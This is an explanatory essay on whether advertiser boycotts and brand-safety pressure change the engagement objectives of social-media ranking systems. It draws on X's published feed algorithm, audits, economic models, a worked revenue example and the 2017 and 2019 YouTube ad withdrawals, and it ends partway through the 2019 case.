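# Whether advertiser boycotts and brand-safety pressure correct harmful objectives in AI systems

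## How advertising money reaches the objective of a ranking system

An advertiser boycott is a public withdrawal of advertising spending meant to change a company's conduct. Large companies have pulled their ads from YouTube, Facebook and X (Twitter until July 2023) several times since 2017 over hateful, violent or sexual material on those services. All three use AI systems to choose what each person sees. Such a system tries to increase a measurable quantity, its *optimization objective*, such as predicted viewing time or the predicted number of comments. The objective is *misaligned* if pursuing it harms users or other people, or if it differs from what the system's makers say they want. A boycott could in principle correct a misaligned objective, because the company that sets the objective depends on advertising money. But losing that money affects the objective only indirectly, and the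 company can relieve the pressure at several points before it changes the objective.

Advertisers pay these platforms for the attention of users, who use them for free. *Stop hate for profit* (Hill, 2025), a study of campaigns that use advertisers as leverage, quotes a Facebook filing in which ads account for "substantially all" of the company's revenue. In ProMarket's *The Economics of Content Moderation on Social Media* (2022), the economist Rafael Jiménez-Durán treats the frequency of ads in a feed, called the *ad load*, as the real price users face. A higher load earns the platform more per hour of use but makes people less willing to use the service.

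The harm may fall on someone other than the advertiser, such as a user who spends an evening getting angry, or a person who has never opened the app but becomes the target of a hate campaign there. Economists call the second kind of harm an externality because it falls on someone outside the transaction. Either harm affects the advertiser mainly when it threatens the brand.

### From predicted reactions to an ordered feed

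X offers the best public view of a working system. In January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, the company released the code behind its "For You" feed, and in May it released an update. According to the description that X (2026) published with the code, the process starts when someone opens the feed. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and some from strangers, the latter picked for their similarity to things the person has engaged with before. It drops duplicates, stale posts and authors the person has blocked. A neural network then takes the person's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. Liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post and following its author are all on the list, and so are muting, blocking and reporting. Each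 probability gets a weight, and the system adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

Reposts and likes carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. After some adjustments, including one that keeps a single author from filling the screen, the system sorts the posts by score and shows the top of the list. Ordering content by the reactions it will probably get is called *engagement ranking*.

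The ranking depends heavily on the weight given to each predicted action. Twitter published an earlier set of weights in 2023. According to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets. In an invented example, a photo of a dog has a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while an insulting political post has a 2% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. With Twitter's weights, the dog photo scores 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32 and the insult scores 0.01 + 1.35 = 1.36, so the insult ranks higher even if nobody at the company likes insults. If the weight of a reply were cut from 27 to 0.5, the dog photo would rank higher, with 0.055 to the insult's 0.035.

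The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* lists similar main targets for other platforms: Facebook uses a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, YouTube uses expected watch time, and TikTok apparently uses a mix of likes, comments and play time.

None of these formulas includes a term for advertisers. All fifteen of X's predictions concern what the user will do, and a separate module inserts ads and keeps them away from sensitive posts. Advertising money influences the weights through the people who set them. Companies test versions of the ranking to find the ones that keep users coming back, and users who return see more ads. So an advertiser who wants a different weight on replies has to give the company's managers a reason to change it.

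### Engagement and what users say they want

A company's actual goals are revenue and contented users, but its ranking system optimizes engagement because it can be measured for every post. The Knight essay points out that no one can measure how one post in one feed affects a person's satisfaction a year later, whereas a click or a comment arrives within seconds. Engineers know that engagement is a proxy. YouTube optimized for clicks until 2012, when it switched to watch time because optimizing for clicks had led to many misleading thumbnails.

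A proxy does no harm as long as it rises and falls with the thing it stands for. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether engagement tracked user satisfaction on Twitter; the audit was published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking had chosen for them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in shuffled order, judging the author's emotions, their own feelings, and whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Because each person rated both sets, the comparison isolates what the ranking adds to the user's own choice of whom to follow.

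Tweets in the engagement feed were angrier than those in the chronological feed by 0.47 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical spread among the chronological tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75.

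The audit's findings on what users wanted are more mixed than summaries tend to suggest. People rated the engagement feed 0.06 higher than the chronological one across all tweets, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that the engagement ranking kept people on the service longer. Engagement was therefore a weak proxy for users' stated preferences across the whole feed, and ranking by it went against those preferences on political tweets.

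Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by that person's own ratings. Anger fell and happiness rose. Hostility fell too, but almost entirely because attacks on the reader's own side disappeared; attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed that gives people what they say they want may therefore be a more comfortable echo chamber, although the re-sorting had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already picked by the engagement ranking. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall. The audit measured only immediate reactions, and a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect of ranking on users' political hostility over periods of up to three months. The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence that the ranking picks angrier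 material. On the latter, Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports a further study, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, with a similar result for X.

Advertisers' leverage also depends on whether toxic material earns money. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) found that it does. In 2022 the researchers recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and for six weeks a browser extension silently hid toxic posts and comments from a random part of the group. It hid text that software estimated more than three in ten readers would call toxic, which was 7% of what the treated users would otherwise have seen. Their time on Facebook fell by 9%, and they saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. Some of the lost time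 went to rivals, as use of other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit, rose by 22%.

A second experiment, with 4,120 people, is evidence against the idea that people used Facebook less because it had become worse for them. People can click on content that leaves them worse off. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, yet there were signs that they wanted more money to read further hateful posts than neutral ones. Profanity without hate showed no such effect.

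### What a boycott has to achieve

A platform that makes its ranking pursue engagement less strongly can therefore expect to lose ad views, so a boycott has to put more revenue at risk than the platform would lose by making that change. For a boycott to change the ranking formula, five conditions must all hold.

Advertisers can only respond to harm they notice. Software places their ads automatically, and Ahmad and colleagues (2024), whose work the 2025 field experiment cites, found that advertisers did not know about misinformation near their ads. An ad beside a terrorist video is easy to screenshot and report in the news, whereas a feed that makes millions of people a little angrier at their neighbors is not.

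They then have to trace the harm to the platform, which can blame whoever wrote the post. Neither side is entirely right. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats negativity on Twitter as a joint product of users and the algorithm, which adapt to each other. When both contribute to a harm, it is easy to shift the blame.

The money advertisers withdraw has to be large relative to the platform's total revenue, and it is often smaller than campaigners hope. Facebook's chief operating officer told investors in 2019 that the top 100 advertisers brought in less than 20% of revenue. Hill cites this figure to show how little even famous brands matter to a platform with millions of smaller advertisers.

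They have to stay away long enough that waiting for them to return costs more than giving in.

Last, advertisers have to reject any remedy short of a changed objective, which is the condition that conflicts most with their own interests. A brand mostly worries about *adjacency*, meaning what its ad appears next to, and it can buy reports on this from verification vendors, firms that classify content and track where ads run. Nobody sells it a comparable report on ranking weights. Even X, which is unusually open, describes the formula and the signs of the weights but not their values. One of the field experiment's researchers proposed in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) that regulators monitor the metrics that recommendation algorithms optimize, which would at least let outsiders know whether a company had changed them.

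If each condition had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about 17% of the time. The conditions are surely not independent, since an advertiser angry enough to leave for a year is also harder to placate, so the true figure could be much higher. Still, the multiplication shows why a boycott that looks strong at every stage can have little effect.

The company can respond in four ways, and X's published system makes it easy to see where each would act. A *promise* is a public statement, such as an apology, a pledge or the announcement of a new advisory council, and changes no part of the system. A *placement change* alters where ads appear but leaves the content and its ranking alone. At X, it would change the module that positions ads. This category includes *demonetization*, the removal of ads from content that stays online, which YouTube relied on after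 the 2017 withdrawal. A *content-rule change* alters what people may post or what an AI system may generate. At X, it would change the filters that remove spam and gore. An *objective change* alters the quantity the system optimizes or the weights within it, as when the weight of a reply dropped in the example of the dog and the insult.

Platforms often *demote* material, showing it to fewer people without deleting it. If software flags certain posts and the system lowers their scores, those posts move down the feed, while everything else still competes on engagement. Whether this is a new objective or a patch on the old one depends on how much of the feed the demotion covers.

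It is also hard to attribute a rule to a boycott. A rule that follows a boycott may not have been caused by it, since platforms had rules before advertisers complained. In Bocconi University's *Toxicity Threshold*, Jiménez-Durán notes that SixDegrees.com, an early social network, had terms of service in 1998 that closely resemble today's. Platforms also have a reason to moderate even when advertisers don't object to the content, because moderation can keep users on the platform longer. In an experiment he described in ProMarket in 2022, Jiménez-Durán collected 6,000 hateful tweets and reported a random half of them to Twitter. When the tweet was a reply, reporting it increased the time the attacked user spent on the platform by 13%.

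### Two models of the platform's choice

*Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology* (Liu, Yildirim and Zhang, 2021) models what a profit-seeking platform would do when moderation gains some users and loses others. Users' opinions range from 0 (mild) to 1 (extreme). All users benefit from posting, and extreme users benefit most. They also enjoy reading, up to a maximum value *v*, but dislike posts more extreme than their own. The platform chooses a cut-off and removes everything above it.

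An ad-funded platform earns a fixed sum per user, so it wants as many users as possible. Removing the most extreme users draws in milder ones, but this raises the total only if users care enough about reading compared with posting. The best cut-off is then √(2*v*). A subscription platform also sets a fee, and its best cut-off, when it moderates at all, is √(2*v*/3). If *v* is 0.32, the ad-funded platform sets its cut-off at 0.8 and removes the most extreme fifth of users, while the subscription platform sets its cut-off at about 0.46 and removes more than half. However, the subscription platform moderates in fewer situations, because the fee has already driven off many of the mild users whom moderation would please. Charging users can therefore lead to stricter moderation or to none, depending on who the users are.

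Liu and colleagues also find that more accurate moderation software always benefits a platform that sells subscriptions but may not benefit one funded by ads. An inaccurate filter lets some extreme users stay, and each of them is worth as much to advertisers as any other user. If that is right, a company that complains its tools are not good enough yet may be choosing not to improve them.

The formula also matters for boycotts because the price that advertisers pay per user does not appear in the ad-funded platform's cut-off. If the price halves, the platform earns half as much, but its best cut-off is still √(2v). Within this model, a general fall in ad prices therefore doesn't make the platform stricter unless the fall is large enough to make it switch to subscriptions. The model leaves out any link between the price of an ad and the content around it, so it cannot describe advertisers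 who pay more for a cleaner platform.

*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) includes that link and offers an explanation for why people spend so long on content that seems to hurt them. Harmful content can complement time, meaning that it makes the whole visit worse but the next minute harder to give up. For example, a user who hates coming across an offensive post may still open the comments to see who has answered it. A platform that sells users' time to advertisers gains from such posts, while one that sells subscriptions loses because people will pay less for a visit they enjoy less. This contrast weakens when users value one another's activity. The online appendix shows that even a subscription platform may then want harmful content for the activity it creates. It also shows that an ad-funded platform can profit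 from displaying harmful posts while removing some of them, which would reconcile the finding that hiding toxic posts reduces engagement with the finding that punishing them can increase it.

In this second model, the ad price depends on the share of content that is harmful, and a boycott acts on that dependence. The platform responds to how steeply the price falls as the harmful share rises. If the price falls by the same amount whatever the platform shows, the platform has no reason to show anything different. And if it can satisfy advertisers by keeping their ads away from harmful posts, the price stops depending on how many such posts there are. Jiménez-Durán argued in 2022, for much the same reason, that moderation is not essential for brand safety, because a platform can protect brands by adjusting where and how heavily it shows ads.

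### A worked example

Suppose a platform sells 100 hours of attention at $1 an hour, and users spend 5 of those hours on harmful content. Advertisers find out and boycott the platform, and the price drops by 10%. If the platform does nothing, it earns $90.

If the platform changes the objective, advertisers return and the price goes back to $1, but the new feed is less gripping, so attention falls to 92 hours and the platform earns $92. If it instead takes the ads off the 5 harmful hours, the advertisers are also satisfied, and it sells the other 95 hours at $1 each for $95. The second option earns more, so the platform chooses it, and the ranking system keeps recommending the same 5 hours of harmful content. If a weaker boycott lowers the price by only 4%, doing nothing earns $96, which is more than either change.

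| Response | Hours sold | Revenue if the boycott cuts the price by 10% | Revenue if it cuts the price by 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | $90 | $96 |
| Take ads off harmful content | 95 | $95 | $95 |
| Change the objective | 92 | $92 | $92 |

Changing the objective reduces time on the platform by 8 hours, although only 5 of those hours were harmful. People spent the other 3 on harmless content, but only because something harmful had drawn them in or kept them there. This is the complementarity in the second model. The proportions are plausible. In the field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding 7% of content across three platforms was accompanied by a 9% drop in time on Facebook.

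For the objective change to be the most profitable option, at least one of these numbers has to change, most likely the loss of attention. The new ranking wins under the 10% boycott if it loses fewer than 5 hours, and under the 4% boycott if it loses fewer than 4. Users would therefore have to replace some of the harmful content with other content on the same platform, and the evidence on whether they would is mixed. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform in which random delivery replaced the ranking. Exposure to toxic posts fell by 27%, mainly because the people most interested in them used the platform less. Random delivery is a very crude alternative, though. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a gentler one, which gave less weight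 to the most prolific posters and made toxic posts less likely to appear. It reduced toxic exposure, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before. Enjoyment doesn't measure the hours of attention that the platform sells, but the result suggests that the assumed loss of 8 hours may be too pessimistic for a well-designed change.

When a platform reforms, part of what it loses goes to rivals that have not reformed, so each platform would probably lose less if they all reformed at once. They are unlikely to do so on their own. *Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) models a dominant platform and a smaller rival whose users do not fully take account of the harm to themselves, and finds that the outcome best for users never emerges. When users leave the dominant platform, their departure can even lead platforms to show more harmful content.

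The amount of harmful content also matters. If users spent 10 hours on it instead of 5, taking the ads off would leave 90 hours to sell. Changing the objective would then earn the most under the 10% boycott, at $92, provided it still reduced users' time by only 8 hours. Moving the ads loses little revenue when harmful content is rare, so a platform with a small but vivid problem is the least likely to change its ranking.

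Advertisers control how far the price falls and for how long. In the example, they returned at full price as soon as their ads had moved. Had they kept the price more than about 3.2% below $1 until the objective changed, 95 hours would have earned less than $92, and the platform would have earned more by changing the objective. The price cut would also have to last. If a boycott lowers the price by 10% for three months, a platform that does nothing loses 2.5% over the year, keeping $97.50 of every $100. For the objective change to earn more than waiting over that year, the boycott would have to last almost ten months.

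## The 2017 advertiser withdrawal from YouTube

The platform in the worked example earned the most by removing ads from harmful content without changing how it ranked content. YouTube faced a similar choice in 2017, after a newspaper found ads for well-known brands on terrorist videos.

On February 9 of that year, The Times of London (2017) reported that hundreds of Western brands had ads on extremist or inflammatory content. Its reporters saw an ad for a Mercedes a few seconds into a YouTube video that displayed the Isis flag and praised jihad. An ad for Marie Curie, a hospice charity, ran on a video promoting Combat 18, a violent pro-Nazi group. Neither organization had picked the video, because agencies bought ad space for their clients through automated auctions. When someone opens a page, software sends their browsing history to an exchange, and agencies bid almost instantly to show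 them an ad. A carmaker will pay extra to reach someone who has been looking at cars, whatever they are looking at now. Advertisers relied on exclusion lists of sites and words to keep ads away from unsuitable pages, but the lists had missed these videos.

The ads also earned money for the people who posted the videos. YouTube gave them 55% of the revenue, at typical rates of $5 to $8 per thousand views or clicks, but Google, YouTube's owner, had to approve them first. So besides objecting to where their ads appeared, the brands objected that their budgets might be funding extremists.

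### Who left and what it cost

The withdrawal began five weeks later, when The Times published more examples. *UK government, advertisers pull YouTube ads* (Degun, 2017) reported that the British government, Transport for London, the Guardian, Channel 4 and L'Oréal had pulled their ads by March 20. Three days later, AT&T, Starbucks, Pepsi and other large American brands were doing the same, according to MarTech's *Timeline*, which puts the total at more than 250 advertisers. Some advertisers withdrew only partly. General Motors kept its ads on YouTube's home page, and Walmart and Johnson & Johnson kept buying space on the popular channels that YouTube sold as a premium package.

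These advertisers' requests were fairly narrow. A British government spokesman quoted in Fortune (2017) wanted reassurance that Google had the technical expertise "to stop our adverts appearing in the wrong places". The Guardian also complained about where its ads ran and wanted guarantees.

Axios' *Google* (2017) reported that, according to a Google executive, most of the advertisers who had paused were spending again by December 2017. Business Insider cites a count by the research firm MediaRadar, which found that 82% of YouTube's 50 biggest advertisers in early 2017 were buying ads there in early 2018. That figure is hard to interpret, because some of the 50 had probably never left and others might have stopped anyway. Procter & Gamble, the biggest advertiser in the United States, stayed away for 13 months, until April 2018, and AT&T stayed away for almost two years, until January 2019.

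The best-known figure for the boycott's cost, $750 million, is a forecast that analysts at the brokerage Nomura Instinet made in March 2017, when the boycott was only days old. Tubefilter's *Facing $750 Million Ad Boycott, YouTube Implements Broader Demonetization Policies* described the sum as 7.5% of Google's expected revenue of $10.2 billion. Google's revenue that year was $110.5 billion, so the $10.2 billion was probably an estimate for YouTube alone. The analysts had to estimate YouTube's revenue because Google did not publish it at the time.

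Alphabet, Google's parent company, first published YouTube's ad revenue with its results for 2019. The ads brought in $8.15 billion in 2017, $11.16 billion in 2018 and $15.15 billion in 2019, growing 37% and then 36%. There is no figure for 2016, so outsiders cannot calculate how much growth YouTube lost in 2017, the year of the boycott. If the forecast was right, the boycott took about 8% of what YouTube's ads would otherwise have earned that year, a little less than the 10% price cut in the worked example, but only 0.7% of Google's revenue. The 37% growth in 2018 came even though AT&T was absent all year and Procter & Gamble for the first few months.

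### What YouTube changed

On March 17, Google's British managing director promised advertisers more control over their ads, and three days later the company's head for Europe apologized. On March 21, Google's chief business officer also apologized and announced the first concrete measures in *Expanded safeguards for advertisers* (Schindler, 2017).

The changes were mostly controls for advertisers. Google changed the default settings so that ads avoided "potentially objectionable content" unless the advertiser opted in. It also let companies exclude sites and channels from all their campaigns at once. Later, as Kumar (2019) describes in *The algorithmic dance*, advertisers could exclude five categories of video, among them "Tragedy and conflict" and "Sensitive social issues", which included news commentary and documentaries about wars. All of these controls affected where ads appeared. YouTube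 also refunded advertisers for some ads that had already run, which Kumar calls unprecedented in the digital era.

Advertisers can refuse a category of videos only if the videos have been sorted into categories. People were uploading more than 400 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so the controls depended on machine classification. Google said that its new software found five times as many unsuitable videos as before, and by October its staff had reviewed more than a million videos by hand to improve the software. Insofar as the software decided which videos could carry ads, this was also placement change.

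YouTube also used machine learning to enforce its rules on violent extremism, and in the summer of 2017 it added a rule for videos with inflammatory religious or supremacist content that broke no existing policy. These videos would now appear behind a warning, without ads or comments, and YouTube would make them less visible. This was a change to the content rules, but because it reduced visibility, it came closer than the other measures to changing how YouTube ranked videos. It is unclear how much advertisers contributed to the change. Schindler had promised in March to reconsider what YouTube allowed as well as what could earn money. But a committee of British MPs had been attacking Google, Facebook and Twitter over extremist propaganda since August 2016, before any advertiser left.

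For ordinary creators the most important response was demonetization, which counts as a placement change. YouTube wrote guidelines for "advertiser-friendly" content, and software removed the ads from videos that seemed to break them. The guidelines ruled out ads on most videos about war, terrorism, political conflict or sexual abuse, even if they were news or showed nothing graphic. Creators could appeal to a human reviewer only if the video had at least 1,000 views within a week or the channel had more than 10,000 subscribers.

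Finally, YouTube restricted which channels could earn from ads at all. In April 2017 it began to require 10,000 lifetime views. In January 2018 it replaced this with 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing over the past year, and it applied the new threshold to existing channels from February 20. YouTube (2018) told creators that 99% of the affected channels had made less than $100 in the past year. Google (2018) told advertisers that the remaining creators accounted for more than 95% of YouTube's reach. The platform in the worked example gave up 5 of its 100 hours to satisfy advertisers, and YouTube apparently gave up no larger a share. Google also promised to have people review every channel in its premium package and brought in outside verification vendors.

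The threshold was another change to ad placement. It was an odd one because it measured channels partly by watch time, which YouTube's ranking was also designed to increase. Channels the ranking favored would therefore qualify for ads sooner, whether or not their videos were harmful, although YouTube said it would also consider rule violations and reports of abuse.

YouTube kept the threshold long after the boycott ended, but in November 2020 it began to allow ads on videos whose creators earned nothing from them. Since then the threshold has mainly determined which creators get paid, rather than where ads appear. YouTube has now announced what it calls the first significant changes to the program since 2018, citing the platform's growth. From February 2027, new applicants will need 8,000 hours of viewing, or 20 million views of short videos in 90 days.

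### Whether demonetization affected recommendations

YouTube did not announce any change to its recommendation system's objective in response to the 2017 boycott, and its better-known changes to recommendations came in 2019. But many creators believed that YouTube also stopped recommending videos once it removed their ads. If they were right, the boycott affected which videos YouTube recommended, even though advertisers had not asked for that.

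Jörg Sprave, a German creator of slingshot videos, published the most striking evidence. His channel statistics, which Kumar reproduces, show views dropping when YouTube demonetized his videos and recovering when it restored the ads. A YouTube engineer had said that the recommendation system received no information about a video's ad status. YouTube's representatives qualified this in their reply to Sprave, saying that whatever had caused a video to lose its ads could also count against it in search and recommendations.

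Kumar finds this unconvincing and argues that only coordination between the two systems could explain why the timing matched so exactly. But a shared label would produce the same pattern. If software wrongly marks a video as violent and both systems use that mark, the video loses ads and recommendations together, then regains both when a reviewer corrects the mistake. Sprave's graphs fit either account. Even YouTube's own explanation implies that a judgment about content could affect both a video's income and its audience.

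Dunna, Keith and colleagues looked for the link on a larger scale in *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* (2022). They followed 354,884 videos from 9,695 channels for about seven weeks in the summer of 2020, checking each video's page code for signs of ads at least every two hours. About 13% of the videos lacked ads at some point, and most of those lacked them throughout the study. Only 0.48% visibly lost their ads after publication, and some of those later got them back.

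The researchers did not observe recommendations, and they had only each channel's total views, not views for individual videos. For each demonetized video, they divided the views its channel gained in the week after demonetization by the views it gained in the week before. A channel that went from 10,000 new views to 9,000 would score 0.9. For videos that kept their ads, they made the same calculation around a date seven days after they started tracking the video.

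Growth slowed by an average of 9.9% around 226 demonetized videos and rose by 1.9% around 77,166 videos that had kept their ads. The difference is 11.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.9 to 21.5. Almost all of it comes from channels with between 100,000 and a million subscribers:

| Subscribers | Demonetized videos (channels) | Difference in growth, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
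|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 56 (36) | +16.1 | −1.4 to +36.0 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 126 (44) | −30.1 | −43.7 to −12.1 |
| Over 1 million | 44 (29) | +5.4 | −4.6 to +16.3 |

If YouTube were simply recommending demonetized videos less, small channels should suffer too, but the estimate for them is in the opposite direction. The main result therefore depends on 44 channels. It is also less certain than the interval suggests, because the calculation treats videos from the same channel as independent. Among the 88 demonetized videos that had captions, growth had risen by 24%. The researchers say they cannot claim to have shown cause and effect. For instance, a creator who loses income may post less, and a video that looks unsuitable for ads may also put viewers off.

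*Conspiracy Brokers* (2022), a study of conspiracy videos on YouTube, found that videos with ads had more views than those without, and suggested that YouTube may promote videos it can earn from. The causation could easily run the other way, because YouTube's eligibility threshold restricts ad earnings to channels that already have an audience.

A link between demonetization and recommendation is therefore plausible, and YouTube has more or less admitted that the two share a label, but nobody has measured the link directly. Even if it exists, it demotes particular videos without changing the recommendation system's objective. The label would also track what advertisers disliked, so a careful report about a war could lose its audience along with the propaganda.

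### What creators did when the money stopped

YouTube's recommender can recommend only the videos people upload. Demonetization could therefore have made the platform less harmful without any change to the ranking, if creators who lost their ad money stopped making harmful videos.

Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh (2023), in *Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply*, studied how creators responded to losing payment when they fell below YouTube's 2018 eligibility threshold. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off on the assumption that they are otherwise similar. Creators who lost eligibility produced fewer and worse videos than those who kept it. This is good evidence that payment affects how much people make. But the threshold excluded creators because their channels were small, so the study provides little evidence about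 whether YouTube ended up with less harmful material.

Some creators could also earn money on Patreon, a service where fans pay a monthly subscription for a creator's posts. *YouTube "Adpocalypse"* (Andres, Rossi and Tremblay, 2023), named after the creators' term for the boycott and its aftermath, studies these creators. Its model gives each creator a fixed amount of effort to divide between the two sites. YouTube pays the same for every hour of work, while Patreon pays less for each additional hour because creators do the most profitable things first. Suppose the first hour on Patreon earns $30 and every further hour earns a dollar less. If YouTube pays $20 an hour, the creator spends 10 hours on Patreon, because an eleventh would earn no more than YouTube pays. If demonetization cuts YouTube's rate to $15, the creator spends 15 hours on Patreon. Because toxic content now loses creators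 money only on YouTube, the model also predicts that there will be less of it there and more on Patreon.

To test this, the researchers took about 11,000 creators in Patreon's video category and compared those who linked to a YouTube channel (85%) with those who never did. Anything that affected Patreon in general would affect both groups, but a change at YouTube would affect only the first. The data run from August 2017 to August 2018, and they treated the change as starting in December 2017, when YouTube's chief executive announced a wider crackdown. From then on, relative to the Patreon-only group, creators who were also on YouTube published about 8% more posts per month in the months when they posted, and gained about 13% more subscribers and 14% more income. The increase in posts came from those for paying subscribers.

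Software that rates text for toxicity gave their posts a combined score about 9% higher, mainly because creators posted more; the average score per post hardly changed. The software rated only titles, since most of the posts were behind a paywall, and the sample leaves out anyone who had deleted their Patreon page by 2022. A larger limitation is that Andres and colleagues did not measure toxicity on YouTube. The rise on Patreon matches their prediction, but it is unclear whether the toxic material left YouTube or appeared in both places.

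If toxic content did move to Patreon, that may have been an improvement. Patreon doesn't steer users toward creators they haven't heard of, so a toxic post there reaches only people who have chosen to pay for it. But creators need a public platform to find those subscribers, and many use YouTube. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022) raises the possibility that a demonetized creator who collects money from viewers directly still has good financial reasons to publish hateful or false videos on YouTube. In that case, the videos stay on YouTube without ads, and the ranking system can recommend them as before.

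### The case that the boycott worked

The withdrawal succeeded on the advertisers' own terms. Within a week of the first departures, Google had apologized repeatedly and changed its default settings, although the forecast loss was less than 1% of its revenue. By the end of the year it had pledged to assign 10,000 people to work on inappropriate content. Companies that held out longer got stricter safeguards. Star Tribune's *P&G ends its YouTube advertising boycott, but with a catch* (2018) reported that Procter & Gamble planned to return only on videos it had reviewed and approved, from fewer than 10,000 channels, down from about 3 million. Tubefilter (2019) quoted an AT&T executive as saying the company wanted "a near-zero chance" of its ads appearing beside objectionable content. The executive credited YouTube's higher threshold for channels to carry ads with clearing out fringe channels.

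*Conspiracy Brokers* provides some independent evidence of a lasting effect on ad placement. Even the conspiracy videos that carried ads showed one on only about 20% of visits, against almost 50% for a comparison set of videos. The boycott also addressed more than appearances, because the Times had found that brands might be paying extremists. Cutting off that income has some value even if the videos stay online. That and the rule against inflammatory videos are about as much as anyone could expect from companies that had asked only about their ads.

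The advertisers' terms left out most of the harm. Removing ads from extremist videos did not help a person whom YouTube led from one such video to the next. Even the placement measures had gaps. In April 2018 CNN found ads from more than 300 advertisers on videos that endorsed white supremacy, pedophilia and other extreme positions. Procter & Gamble confirmed its return a few days later. It could do so safely because it advertised only on channels it had approved. The 2017 withdrawal arguably met the first two of the five conditions for a boycott to change a ranking formula, since the advertisers had noticed a harm and blamed the platform for it. It clearly failed the last, because they accepted a remedy that left the objective unchanged.

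### The cost to creators

Many of the creators who lost income because of that remedy had done nothing harmful. Bloomberg interviewed a dozen creators and their business partners in December 2017, and *YouTube Advertising Crackdown Puts Some Creators Out of Work* (Davies, 2017) reported that some had lost as much as 80% of their monthly sales. Joe Taylor, who filmed his motorcycle rides for more than 750,000 followers, saw his income drop from $6,000 a month to about $1,000 and took a job driving a dump truck. YouTube's software had flagged almost every video he posted. Reviewers cleared all but one on appeal, but by then the videos had gone without ads for the first day or two, when a video gets most of its views.

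The software often failed to account for context. Kumar describes a man who builds kayaks from thin strips of wood, a method called "strip building". YouTube flagged his videos whenever he put the word "strip" in the title, and the flag disappeared when he took it out. The host of a political talk show said his team had become more careful about the words in its titles. In media that depend on advertising, such caution can spread well beyond what the rules forbid. Kumar compares it to American television, where sponsors once paid professional screeners to watch programs for sex, violence and religion.

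Dunna and colleagues found that YouTube restored ads to 41% of the demonetized videos from channels with more than a million subscribers, but to only 20% of those from channels with fewer than 100,000. The median wait was 228 hours for the small channels and 113 for the large ones. Robyn Caplan and Tarleton Gillespie call this kind of unequal treatment "tiered governance", meaning that a platform applies different rules to different classes of user. They drew on interviews and on 90 videos in which creators talked about losing their ads, and they described the emotional toll of not knowing why. Dunna and colleagues also found unusually high rates of demonetization among videos about Islam, and when they watched a selection they could not see the reason. Videos that mentioned Black Lives Matter or LGBTQ topics lost their ads about as often as other videos, but YouTube restored their ads less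 often.

Some of this evidence comes from people with a grievance, and some channels did well. YouTube said the number of channels earning at least $100,000 a year grew by 40% during 2017. Sprave told Kumar that channels with recipes or lullabies were earning many times what they used to, presumably because advertisers who had left riskier videos still had budgets to spend. Sprave stopped making videos full time in July 2018 and went back to a regular job.

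## YouTube's recommendation system and the 2019 withdrawal over children's videos

Advertisers left YouTube again in November 2017, eight months after the withdrawal over extremist videos, and in February 2019. Both times, the reason was that people were posting sexual comments on videos of children. The 2019 complaint also covered YouTube's recommendations, so that withdrawal is a more direct test of whether pressure from advertisers can change what the system recommends.

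### The withdrawals of 2017 and 2019

Most of the videos were innocent ones that children or their parents had uploaded and strangers had found. In November 2017, journalists at The Verge sent YouTube examples. On November 22, the company promised to turn off all comments on any video where it detected predatory behavior, according to The Verge's *YouTube says it will block predatory comment sections on videos of minors* (2017).

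Two days later The Times of London reported that dozens of brands had ads on such videos. The Drum (2017) named Adidas, Mars, Diageo, Deutsche Bank, Amazon and eBay among them. Diageo, HP, Cadbury and Adidas froze their spending at once, and Mars, Lidl and Deutsche Bank followed. PR News' *Brands Encounter New Danger With Their YouTube Ad Placements* reported Deutsche Bank's complaint that its agency had already applied filters to prevent this, so the controls that advertisers relied on had failed at least one of them. YouTube replied that there "shouldn't be any ads running on this content", in a statement quoted in SBS's *Advertisers shun YouTube over kid videos*. That was a promise about ad placement, and YouTube had made its promise about comments before the advertisers left, so their withdrawal can't have caused the earlier promise.

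The comments continued, and on February 17, 2019, the video blogger Matt Watson posted a 20-minute video about them that had 1.7 million views by the following Wednesday. By then Nestlé's American companies, Epic Games and the German food company Dr. Oetker had paused their ads, and Disney reportedly had too (Bergen, De Vynck and Palmeri, 2019, *Disney, Epic Games Pull YouTube Ads After Blogger Makes 'Pedophilia Ring' Claim*). AT&T, which had resumed advertising only in January, pulled its ads again that week.

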